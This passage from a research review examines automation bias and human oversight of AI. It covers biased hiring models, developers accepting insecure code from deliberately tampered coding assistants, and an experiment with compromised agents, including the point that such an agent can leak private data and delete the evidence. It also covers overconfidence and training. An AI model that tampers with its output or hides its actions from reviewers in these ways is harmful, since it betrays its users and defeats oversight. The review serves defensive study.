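This information made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, but did not follow either very often. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, their choices shifted against women and Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality.

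Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people often overrode both models. Yet the generic model still changed who was chosen. A biased system can affect outcomes even when users often disagree with it, if it pushes them all the same way. People's own preferences also continued to influence their choices when they had the fair model.

The professionals had a financial reason to follow even the discriminatory model, because most would have earned more by always following either model than by choosing for themselves. The experiment therefore tests people's willingness to correct a bias more than their ability to do so. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they got no feedback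 on whether their decisions had been right.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim more directly than the second. Oversight failed to remove the generic model's influence, but the experiment did not test that model deciding by itself, so it doesn't show whether reviewers made the outcomes fairer or less fair than the model alone would have. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar influence in a University of Washington hiring experiment.

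### Tampered coding tools and agents

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) watched 30 professional developers complete three programming tasks. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole passages of code on request, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had altered both assistants to suggest insecure code for these tasks. The developers did not know about the tampering or that the study concerned security.

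The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with a given flaw and, in brackets, how many of them took the flaw directly from the assistant.

| Flaw | No AI tool | Line-completing assistant | Code-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak method of encryption | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| Database query that an attacker can alter | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
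| System command that an attacker can alter | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

Across the four flaws, developers using the code-writing assistant accepted the insecure suggestion 33 times out of 40. They typically skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if it gave the expected output. All the suggested flaws left the program working normally, so this check could not reveal what an attacker might do with the code.

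The database task shows why the comparison group matters. Nine of the ten developers who used the code-writing assistant accepted its insecure query, but nine of the ten without an AI tool also wrote an insecure query. The tampering therefore caused little or no extra harm on that task, though it seems to have caused a good deal on the others.

Developers without an AI tool did better, but not because they were more careful. For the encryption task, most searched the web and found examples that happened to be secure. For the system command, they left an option at its safe default setting. The only one who wrote a secure database query said afterwards that it was an accident. In all three groups, few people checked for security, so the security of the code depended heavily on where it came from.

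Twelve of the developers worked in cybersecurity, and as a group they were not clearly better at rejecting insecure suggestions. One of them had already chosen a secure method of encryption, but ran into an unrelated error and accepted the assistant's weak method while trying to fix it. Several recognised the security issues when the researchers asked about them later, but said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. Others were unfamiliar with good encryption practice. With four specialists in each group, the study can't rule out a modest benefit from expertise.

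The study also had no group using an untampered assistant, so some of the harm may come from accepting AI-written code in general. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers with and without GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant. None produced a fully secure solution in either condition, and many did not recognise that their code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them they would assess its security. An attacker who inserts a flaw through an assistant therefore exploits an existing weakness. The tasks in Oh and colleagues' study were also separate from the developers' real work, and developers may take more care over code they are responsible for.

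Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to AI agents. In *Are You Sure?*, they gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from résumés, with help from agents that the researchers had compromised. Although 75.3% of participants were confident they could notice AI risks, only 8.6% noticed the attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In some scenarios, experts in the subject were more susceptible than other participants.

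These figures include both attacks that reviewers missed because they didn't look and attacks that left nothing for them to see. For example, a compromised agent can send private information to an outsider and delete the evidence, and even a careful reading of its report wouldn't reveal this. A low detection rate also doesn't measure how many people would have suspected an honest agent. But the gap between reviewers' confidence and their detection rate suggests that an institution shouldn't rely on their assurance that they would spot an attack.

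### Why corruption is harder to catch than random error

Errors that consistently lean in one direction add up across decisions instead of partly cancelling out. Suppose a recruiter chooses between a man and a woman in 1,000 equally matched pairs and, without advice, picks the man in 500. A biased system recommends the man in 800 pairs. If the recruiter follows it in one pair out of ten and ignores it in the rest, men get 530 of the jobs (0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 500). A system that recommended men and women equally often would leave the total at 500.

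Reviewers can also mistake a consistent error for a valid rule. They question a system that gives different answers to similar cases, but one that always treats patients over 80 the same way appears to be applying a rule. Vicente and Matute's participants seem to have learned such a rule and applied it to new images. A second reviewer adds little protection if both have learned from the same system.

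Plausible errors give reviewers little to notice. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier catches 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 5% of right ones, because wrong outputs look, on average, 1.39 standard deviations more suspicious than right ones. If corruption reduces that gap to 0.5 standard deviations and the reviewer keeps the same threshold for suspicion, they catch only about 13% of wrong outputs. To catch 40% again, they would have to overturn about 23% of right outputs. An attacker who knows what reviewers check can try to bring the gap close to zero, for example by writing code that runs perfectly but has a security hole.

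The lack of feedback makes both problems last longer. Jones and colleagues found that people came to rely less on a consistently wrong chatbot only when they learned the right answers. They also cite older research in which people sometimes recognised a poor human adviser without feedback, for example when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Participants in the heart-sound trial had a similar clue in the last block and mostly missed it. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their answer. People's own knowledge can apparently replace feedback to some extent, but it helps least on questions where they most need advice.

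In many jobs, feedback arrives late or covers only some decisions. A bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If a model wrongly rejects good applicants from one region and loan officers go along with it, the bank's records won't show the mistake. The model might even look better because there are fewer defaults.

Feedback is not always enough, as the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments showed. Someone who learns the right answer can check a chatbot's advice directly, but the doctors learned whether each patient recovered, which tested the AI's labels only if they compared patients with the same treatment across the two groups. They could have ignored the labels and treated a random half of each group, but a doctor can't ethically withhold a promising treatment from real patients just to check a label. Such a test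 needs an approved trial, which an individual reviewer can't run during normal work.

A model's consistency also makes corruption easier to find for anyone who can compare many cases. Imagine a diagnostic model that is wrong for 5% of patients under 80 and 30% of those over 80. A doctor who sees five patients over 80 in a month would encounter an average of 1.5 errors instead of 0.25, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. A hospital with confirmed diagnoses for 500 such patients would find about 150 errors where it expected 25. For this reason, Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect some malfunctions and biases. The comparison works only if someone establishes the right answers independently of the AI and separates the results by group. It may still miss deliberate tampering that affects only rare inputs, because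 the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

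## How knowledge of AI relates to trust and overconfidence

In the experiment with compromised AI agents, most participants were confident that they could notice AI risks, but few noticed the attack. Institutions would like to know in advance which reviewers will overrate their own checking and which will defer to the system. AI literacy seems an obvious predictor, because people who understand how AI fails should be harder to mislead. Several studies have measured what people know about AI, or think they know, and compared it with their behaviour. None taught participants about AI, so they can show how people differ but not whether a course would change their behaviour.

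### Overestimation and discrimination

Overconfidence here means estimated performance minus actual performance. Someone who thinks they solved 17 problems out of 20 but solved 13 has overestimated by 4.

Discrimination is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. To measure it, researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer and calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Statisticians call this figure the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

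Suppose three reviewers each get 13 answers out of 20 right.

| Reviewer | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Implied estimate of score | Overestimation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 85% | 17 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 65% | 65% | 13 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 95% | 65% | 16.9 | 3.9 | 1 |

Ben knows that about seven of his answers are wrong but can't tell which, so he would have to recheck all 20 to find them. Carla overestimates her score almost as much as Ana does, but she could find every error by rechecking the seven answers she is least sure of. Overestimation makes a reviewer less likely to check at all, and poor discrimination means they don't know which answers to recheck.

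### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT beside the problems on the screen. Participants had to prompt it at least once per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end. A second study analysed data from 452 people, 245 using ChatGPT and 207 working alone. Participants in this study could earn a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

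| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, people who worked alone overestimated their scores about as much as those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored about 3.6 points higher and estimated their scores about 3.5 points higher, so the gap between score and estimate was about the same. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore overstates the evidence. Participants in the first study did show more bias than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the problems without AI, but the second study is the better comparison because both groups worked under the same conditions.

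Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right, with or without ChatGPT. In the second study, the average AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62 for people who used ChatGPT and 0.61 for those who did not. In the first, participants were on average 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones, so their confidence gave them little idea which answers to recheck.

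Participants also overrated ChatGPT. It averaged 13.65 out of 20 (68%) when it solved the problems alone, but people in the first study guessed afterwards that it would have scored 17.7 (89%). A few of them seem to have entered impossible scores above 20, but the average was about the same in groups with no sign of this. Someone who believes ChatGPT is 89% accurate expects about one wrong answer in nine, when nearly one in three is wrong. This may explain why 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

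Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves more than people who do well. At first sight it was present, since the lowest-scoring group in the first study overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But a bias that everyone shares can produce a similar pattern, because someone with a high score has less room to overestimate. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which a person with skill θ solves a problem with probability Φ(θ) but believes the probability to be

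Φ((θ + b)/σ)

where Φ converts a skill level into a probability between 0 and 1. The bias b is the same for everyone in a group. When σ is above 1, people's estimates differ less than their skills do, so the weakest overestimate most. The model put σ at 1.78 and 1.53 for the two groups without AI, but at 1.01 and 1.13 for the groups with ChatGPT. On this analysis, people using ChatGPT shared a general bias, and the weakest were not especially blind to their own performance. ChatGPT had also pulled everyone's scores closer together, which left less variation for the model to explain. No one in the first study scored above 16, so even the average estimate was higher than the best score.

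### Longer answers seem more accurate

The way chatbots present their answers may help explain why people overrate them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

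Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when given the models' ordinary explanations (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, distinguished them much better (0.75 to 0.78). On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers came with no explanation. People trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57). Because the researchers controlled the length, this is firmer evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between confidence and knowledge. But long explanations also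 contained more reasoning, so the experiment does not show that people respond to the number of words alone.

Participants gave much lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to answers that began with "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two happened to agree. People's confidence was then better calibrated, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

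However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing when to doubt a system is useful to a reviewer who can work out the right answer or ask someone who can.

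### Self-rated AI literacy

In two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores on work done with ChatGPT slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). Their actual scores were no better (correlations of −0.06 and −0.04). The ratings came from a 31-item questionnaire, which also covered participants' ability to appraise AI critically and their practical skill with it.

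A correlation of 0.2 is small and accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated technical understanding was associated with overestimating by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 of a problem more, while the average participant overestimated by more than three and a half problems. The other two parts of the questionnaire had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of those four correlations was statistically significant. The second study also linked higher technical ratings with slightly worse discrimination, but the first found no clear link.

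The study can't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's announcement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who tend to rate themselves highly may do so both when estimating their test score and when describing their knowledge of AI. If this tendency accounted for a fifth of the variation in each, it would produce a correlation of 0.2 (√0.2 × √0.2) even if real knowledge of AI had no effect. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more generously.

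Self-flattery probably doesn't fully explain the link, because it should have affected all three parts of the questionnaire about equally. People who know how language models work might trust them more, or assume they would notice the models' mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers could test people's knowledge before the task and compare people with and without ChatGPT. The study gave the questionnaire only to ChatGPT users, so it can't show whether the link is specific to AI.

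The result is still useful to institutions choosing reviewers. Candidates who say they understand AI well may be no better than others at judging the work they do with it, and this evidence suggests they may be slightly worse.

### How reliance changes with experience

Knowledge of AI might affect how readily people take a system's advice, even if it does not help them judge themselves accurately. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft for a few seconds each and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An AI or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

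The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two-fifths of the score was based on how much the person had heard about AI, two-fifths on their experience of programming and AI applications, and the remaining fifth on a two-question quiz. Only 25 people answered both questions correctly, so the quiz could hardly distinguish experts from everyone else.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with no background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits. They call this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, but they did not measure how well people judged their own performance.

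The curve is least certain at high scores, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was about 0.86. The published coefficients imply that the probability of changing an answer was about 19% at 0.86 and would fall to 16% only at a score of 1, which no one had. People with the most background may therefore have been about as likely to change their answers as people with none.

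The measure also counts changes to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate could reflect better judgment or just stubbornness. Another of the paper's results supports better judgment, at least for some people. Among participants who had done poorly in practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. Since the advice was random, changing answers blindly would correct a mistake about half the time.

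A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

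The cadets also scored higher for background in AI (0.41 on average, compared with 0.25), but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. Background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet. However, the researchers tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

The cadets' training in making decisions may have helped, as the researchers suggest. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, although practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. They took the survey in 2025, and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The comparison can't separate the effects of the academy's teaching, what the cadets were like on arrival, and what everyone had learned about AI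 in those three years.

### Willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared AI literacy with receptivity, meaning people's inclination to use AI. Six of its seven studies measured literacy with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions, rather than self-ratings. The other compared countries using statistics on AI jobs, courses and programming.

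Most people expect trust in AI to rise with knowledge of it. When researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would aim AI products at, all chose those who knew more about AI. The researchers' studies generally found the opposite. In one, 234 students rated how much of a writing assignment they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (would not use it) to 5 (would submit its text as written). For every ten more questions a student got right on a test of AI knowledge, the rating was about half a point lower on average.

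Tully and colleagues suggest that people with lower AI literacy are keener to use AI because it seems magical to them. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to be awed by it, and their awe makes them keener to use it. If so, the link should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour. In the final study, with 1,006 participants, the link reversed for tasks that people see as suited to machines. Participants with higher literacy were keener to let AI do these tasks, while in a separate group that considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, those with higher literacy were less keen.

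According to the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), emphasising the magic of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. Even so, in a study with 1,000 participants, people with low AI literacy generally rated AI as less capable and feared it more than people with high literacy did. They were willing to use it despite these doubts.

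Someone's willingness to use a tool does not show how carefully they will check its output. The students' scale came close to measuring this, because it distinguished submitting a chatbot's text unchanged from checking its facts first. But the main analysis used average scores, and a separate analysis found only that students with lower literacy were more likely to use the chatbot at all. The study doesn't show whether those who used it would have checked its text less.

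### Whether the findings conflict

The three lines of research measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. In one, people who knew more about AI were more overconfident. In another, reliance on AI rose with knowledge and then fell. In the third, people who knew more were less enthusiastic.

| Research | Measure of knowledge | Measure of behaviour or attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
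| Law-school problems | Self-ratings | Estimated minus actual score | People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated slightly more |
| Aircraft identification | Mostly exposure to AI, plus a short quiz | Changing an answer after AI advice | Reliance rose with some background, then fell |
| Consumer studies | Mostly multiple-choice tests | Willingness to use AI | People who knew more were usually less willing |

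All three results could be true of the same person. A software engineer may not want a chatbot to write a wedding speech, and may change an answer on an AI's advice less readily than someone new to AI. The same engineer may still be too confident in the answers they produce with ChatGPT, particularly if they assume they would have noticed its mistakes.

The results come closest to conflicting for people who know little about AI. Tully and colleagues found that people with the lowest AI literacy were the most enthusiastic about it, whereas Horowitz and Kahn found that people with no background in AI relied on it less than people with a little. The distinction between exposure to AI and understanding of it may explain the difference. Someone who uses AI applications every day can fail a test of how they work, and would count as experienced in the aircraft study but as having low literacy in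 the consumer studies. No study has used both measures of knowledge and recorded both enthusiasm and reliance in the same people, so this explanation remains a guess.

A self-rating of AI knowledge partly reflects how highly people think of themselves, which makes it a poor tool for studying overconfidence. A test avoids this problem, but it has to be suitably difficult and cover the right knowledge. For example, someone can know how a neural network learns and still not know which errors a particular hospital's software tends to make.

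The three main results do not separate accepting wrong advice from accepting advice in general, so they do not measure over-reliance itself. The follow-up with cadets separated the two and found no clear link between AI background and over-reliance. A study of students, which also looked at their skill in the task, found a similar result.

### Skill in the task itself

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems with suggestions from an AI assistant. Six of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Beforehand, the students rated their programming knowledge, their confidence in it, their AI literacy and how much they enjoyed thinking about programming problems.

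Students who rated their programming knowledge higher more often accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones (r = 0.37). But no measure taken beforehand, including AI literacy, significantly predicted over-reliance. Programming knowledge was much more clearly linked with less under-reliance (r = −0.44). So the better programmers seem to have done well mainly by recognising good suggestions, and the study gives little evidence that they were better at catching bad ones. With only 50 students, a correlation had to be about 0.28 or stronger to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

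Students who accepted more wrong suggestions trusted the assistant more (r = 0.44) and were more satisfied with it (r = 0.35), so user satisfaction is not evidence that a system is working well. Pitts and colleagues suspect a loop in which each unnoticed error strengthens trust and so makes the next one harder to notice. A simpler explanation is that students who missed the errors had no reason to be dissatisfied. The researchers measured trust in this assistant only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether the loop occurred.

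*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student followed good practice, sometimes alone and sometimes with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The paper's overall averages for reliance include the cases people judged alone. The table separates those cases and averages the results across the four ways the researchers presented the AI's advice.

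| Share of judgments that were wrong | Trained tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got wrong, judged alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Cases the AI got wrong, judged with its advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Cases the AI got right, judged alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Cases the AI got right, judged with its advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice from the AI raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the laypeople's by 26. Correct advice lowered error rates by 7 points for tutors and by more than 11 for laypeople. The tutors therefore gave the AI less weight whether it was right or wrong. Unlike the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, the tutors were not clearly better than the less expert group at telling good advice from bad.

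The tutors may not have been more skilled at this task. When they worked alone, they were right 70% of the time and the laypeople 71%. All participants had just completed the same short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old, while the laypeople averaged 39. The tutors' professional training may have made them more confident in their judgment without improving it, although the researchers did not measure confidence.

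Because the AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors' independence made them less accurate. With its advice, they were right in about 72% of cases, compared with 75% for the laypeople. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. If both groups kept the same habits, the tutors would be more accurate than the laypeople only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

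## What training and warnings change

Researchers have tried teaching people that automation bias exists, how often AI fails, what a failure looks like in practice, and how to check an output. Measuring what such a lesson changes requires comparing how trained and untrained people handle wrong outputs. Most of the experiments were small, and the longest course had no untrained group.

In 2010, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is still true if "prevent" means "eliminate". Some lessons have made errors less common, but usually only errors of one kind.

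### Telling crews about the bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The NASA report by Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students did the flight task with the joystick, gauges and map, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. As in the earlier experiment, all of them learned that the automated aid could be wrong, but the rest of their instructions varied.

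| What the researchers told the crews | Wrong prompts followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's prompts | 3.84 |
| They must check every prompt | 3.31 |
| They must check every prompt, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

Crews in the last group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. They followed 43% of the wrong prompts, compared with 64% for crews with the usual training. Telling crews to check had no reliable effect by itself. Adding "Verify" to each on-screen prompt made no difference either, and pairs did no better than people flying alone.

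Skitka reports that the crews who learned about the bias also did significantly better than those who were only ordered to check. This is less certain than it sounds, because the published averages and spreads, with 32 crews in each group, imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.7 errors for the difference. The full lesson clearly worked better than the usual training, but explaining the bias may have added little to the order to check.

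The training did not affect omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, even though it included instructions to watch the gauges when the aid gave no prompt. A prompt gives crews who have just heard about automation bias a definite moment to apply the lesson and check. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them to check, so they would have to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight while the joystick task took most of their attention.

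### Experiencing a failure

Another approach is to let people see the system fail while they learn to use it. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid detects and diagnoses faults, such as a leaking valve, then recommends a repair. Operators can check a diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the clicks record what an operator looked at.

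In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight students and two students, but the gap is still large.

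Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The training was still valuable, because the first missed fault in a hospital or a power plant may be the one that causes harm.

The aid detected the last fault in the test but gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students accepted. Those who had experienced missed faults in training did no better than the others. An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern when the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid reported no fault.

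The students seem to have learned to distrust particular functions of the aid rather than the aid as a whole. That is a sensible response to evidence, but it limits how well such training can protect against corrupted output, because trainers can only rehearse failures that someone has thought of. A radiologist who has practised on bleeds the software missed may be no better prepared for an update that makes it flag harmless shadows.

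Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested whether seeing one false automated diagnosis makes people less likely to accept another. They told 88 engineering students to check every diagnosis before accepting it. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted it (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no detectable difference. Only 11 students made the error, so the result could have looked much weaker if two or three of them had chosen differently.

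Five of those 11 had called up every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but four of the five seem not to have fully taken in what they saw. Training that makes people check more would not have helped them, since they had already made the necessary checks.

Among students who had not received an earlier false diagnosis, 20% accepted the wrong one in this experiment, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment, although both used versions of the same simulation. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Skill in the task itself may therefore have protected them, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

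### Practice at finding errors

Telling people to check a system's output is of little use if they don't know what to look for. One response is to teach them how the technology works, which Chiang and Yin (2022) studied in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Another is to let them practise finding a system's mistakes, which He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried with 234 online participants in *To Err Is AI!*.

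The participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's answer, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and could change their answer. Between two sets of ten reviews, three groups did eight practice exercises. In each, they said whether the AI was right and corrected its highlighting, then immediately learned what they had missed. A fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

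| Groups that did the exercises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI | 67% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relative self-reliance (keeping their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong) | 0.64 | 0.61 |

After practising, people ignored more of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. Their accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but the changes did not differ significantly from those in the group without feedback. Tiredness may explain part of the fall, since the session lasted 51 minutes on average.

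The exercises may also have misled people, because they showed a much less accurate AI than the one in the main task. The AI judged eight reviews in ten correctly in the main task, but only four of the eight in the exercises. Participants already underestimated it before the exercises, when they guessed that it was right about six times in ten, and their guesses hardly changed afterwards. Trainers usually have to show more failures than would occur naturally, because otherwise learners might not see any. They should then also tell learners how often the system fails in normal use.

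The hotel review and spacecraft tasks also differ in how well people can check the advice, and this difference probably matters more. An operator who doubts the aid's diagnosis can look at the tank levels to find out whether it is right. Someone who doubts the AI's verdict on a hotel review has only the review, and people are poor at spotting fakes. Extra suspicion therefore helps the operator by prompting a check that can settle the question, but it mostly leads the review reader to a different guess.

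### Warning people about AI error

A warning takes seconds and costs almost nothing. In earlier experiments on an invented disease, Vicente and Matute found that people copied a biased AI's mistakes and kept making them after the AI was gone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning would help, using the same task of classifying images by their mix of dark and light cells. The simulated AI again misclassified every image of one kind, which made up ten of the 60 images that people classified with its help. They then classified 25 images without it.

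In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The second and third experiments had 198 and 243 online participants. Some read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, while the others read only that AI can help reduce human error. The table gives error rates for the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

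| Group | Error rate with the AI | Error rate later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% of recommendations were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
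| Experiment 3: general warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

The first experiment gives some support for stating a system's error rate. Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer than half as many errors as students given no figure, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors over accuracy, but this goes further than their evidence, since the students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct".

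The general warning, worded the same way in both experiments, worked well in the second and hardly at all in the third, at least while the AI was on. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points. Even after the warning, participants in the third experiment made errors on 32% of the critical images when they had the AI's help, eight times the rate in the group that never had the AI.

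The warning may have done more to keep people from repeating the AI's bias in later work. In the third experiment, once the AI was removed, warned participants had an error rate of 15%, compared with 24% for those who were not warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people had absorbed, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 18 percentage points. In the first two experiments, the warning made no significant difference to how people classified ambiguous new images. In the second, both groups tended to classify these images in line with the AI's bias (59% with the warning and 66% without it).

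A warning can work by correcting people's beliefs about a system only if they overrate it, and these participants did not. In the third experiment, those who had noticed mistakes put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People without the AI classified 96% of the critical images correctly. Someone who is 96% likely to be right has no reason to defer to a system they consider 80% reliable, yet participants followed it on about a third of those images. In the first experiment, the students given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but also made the most errors.

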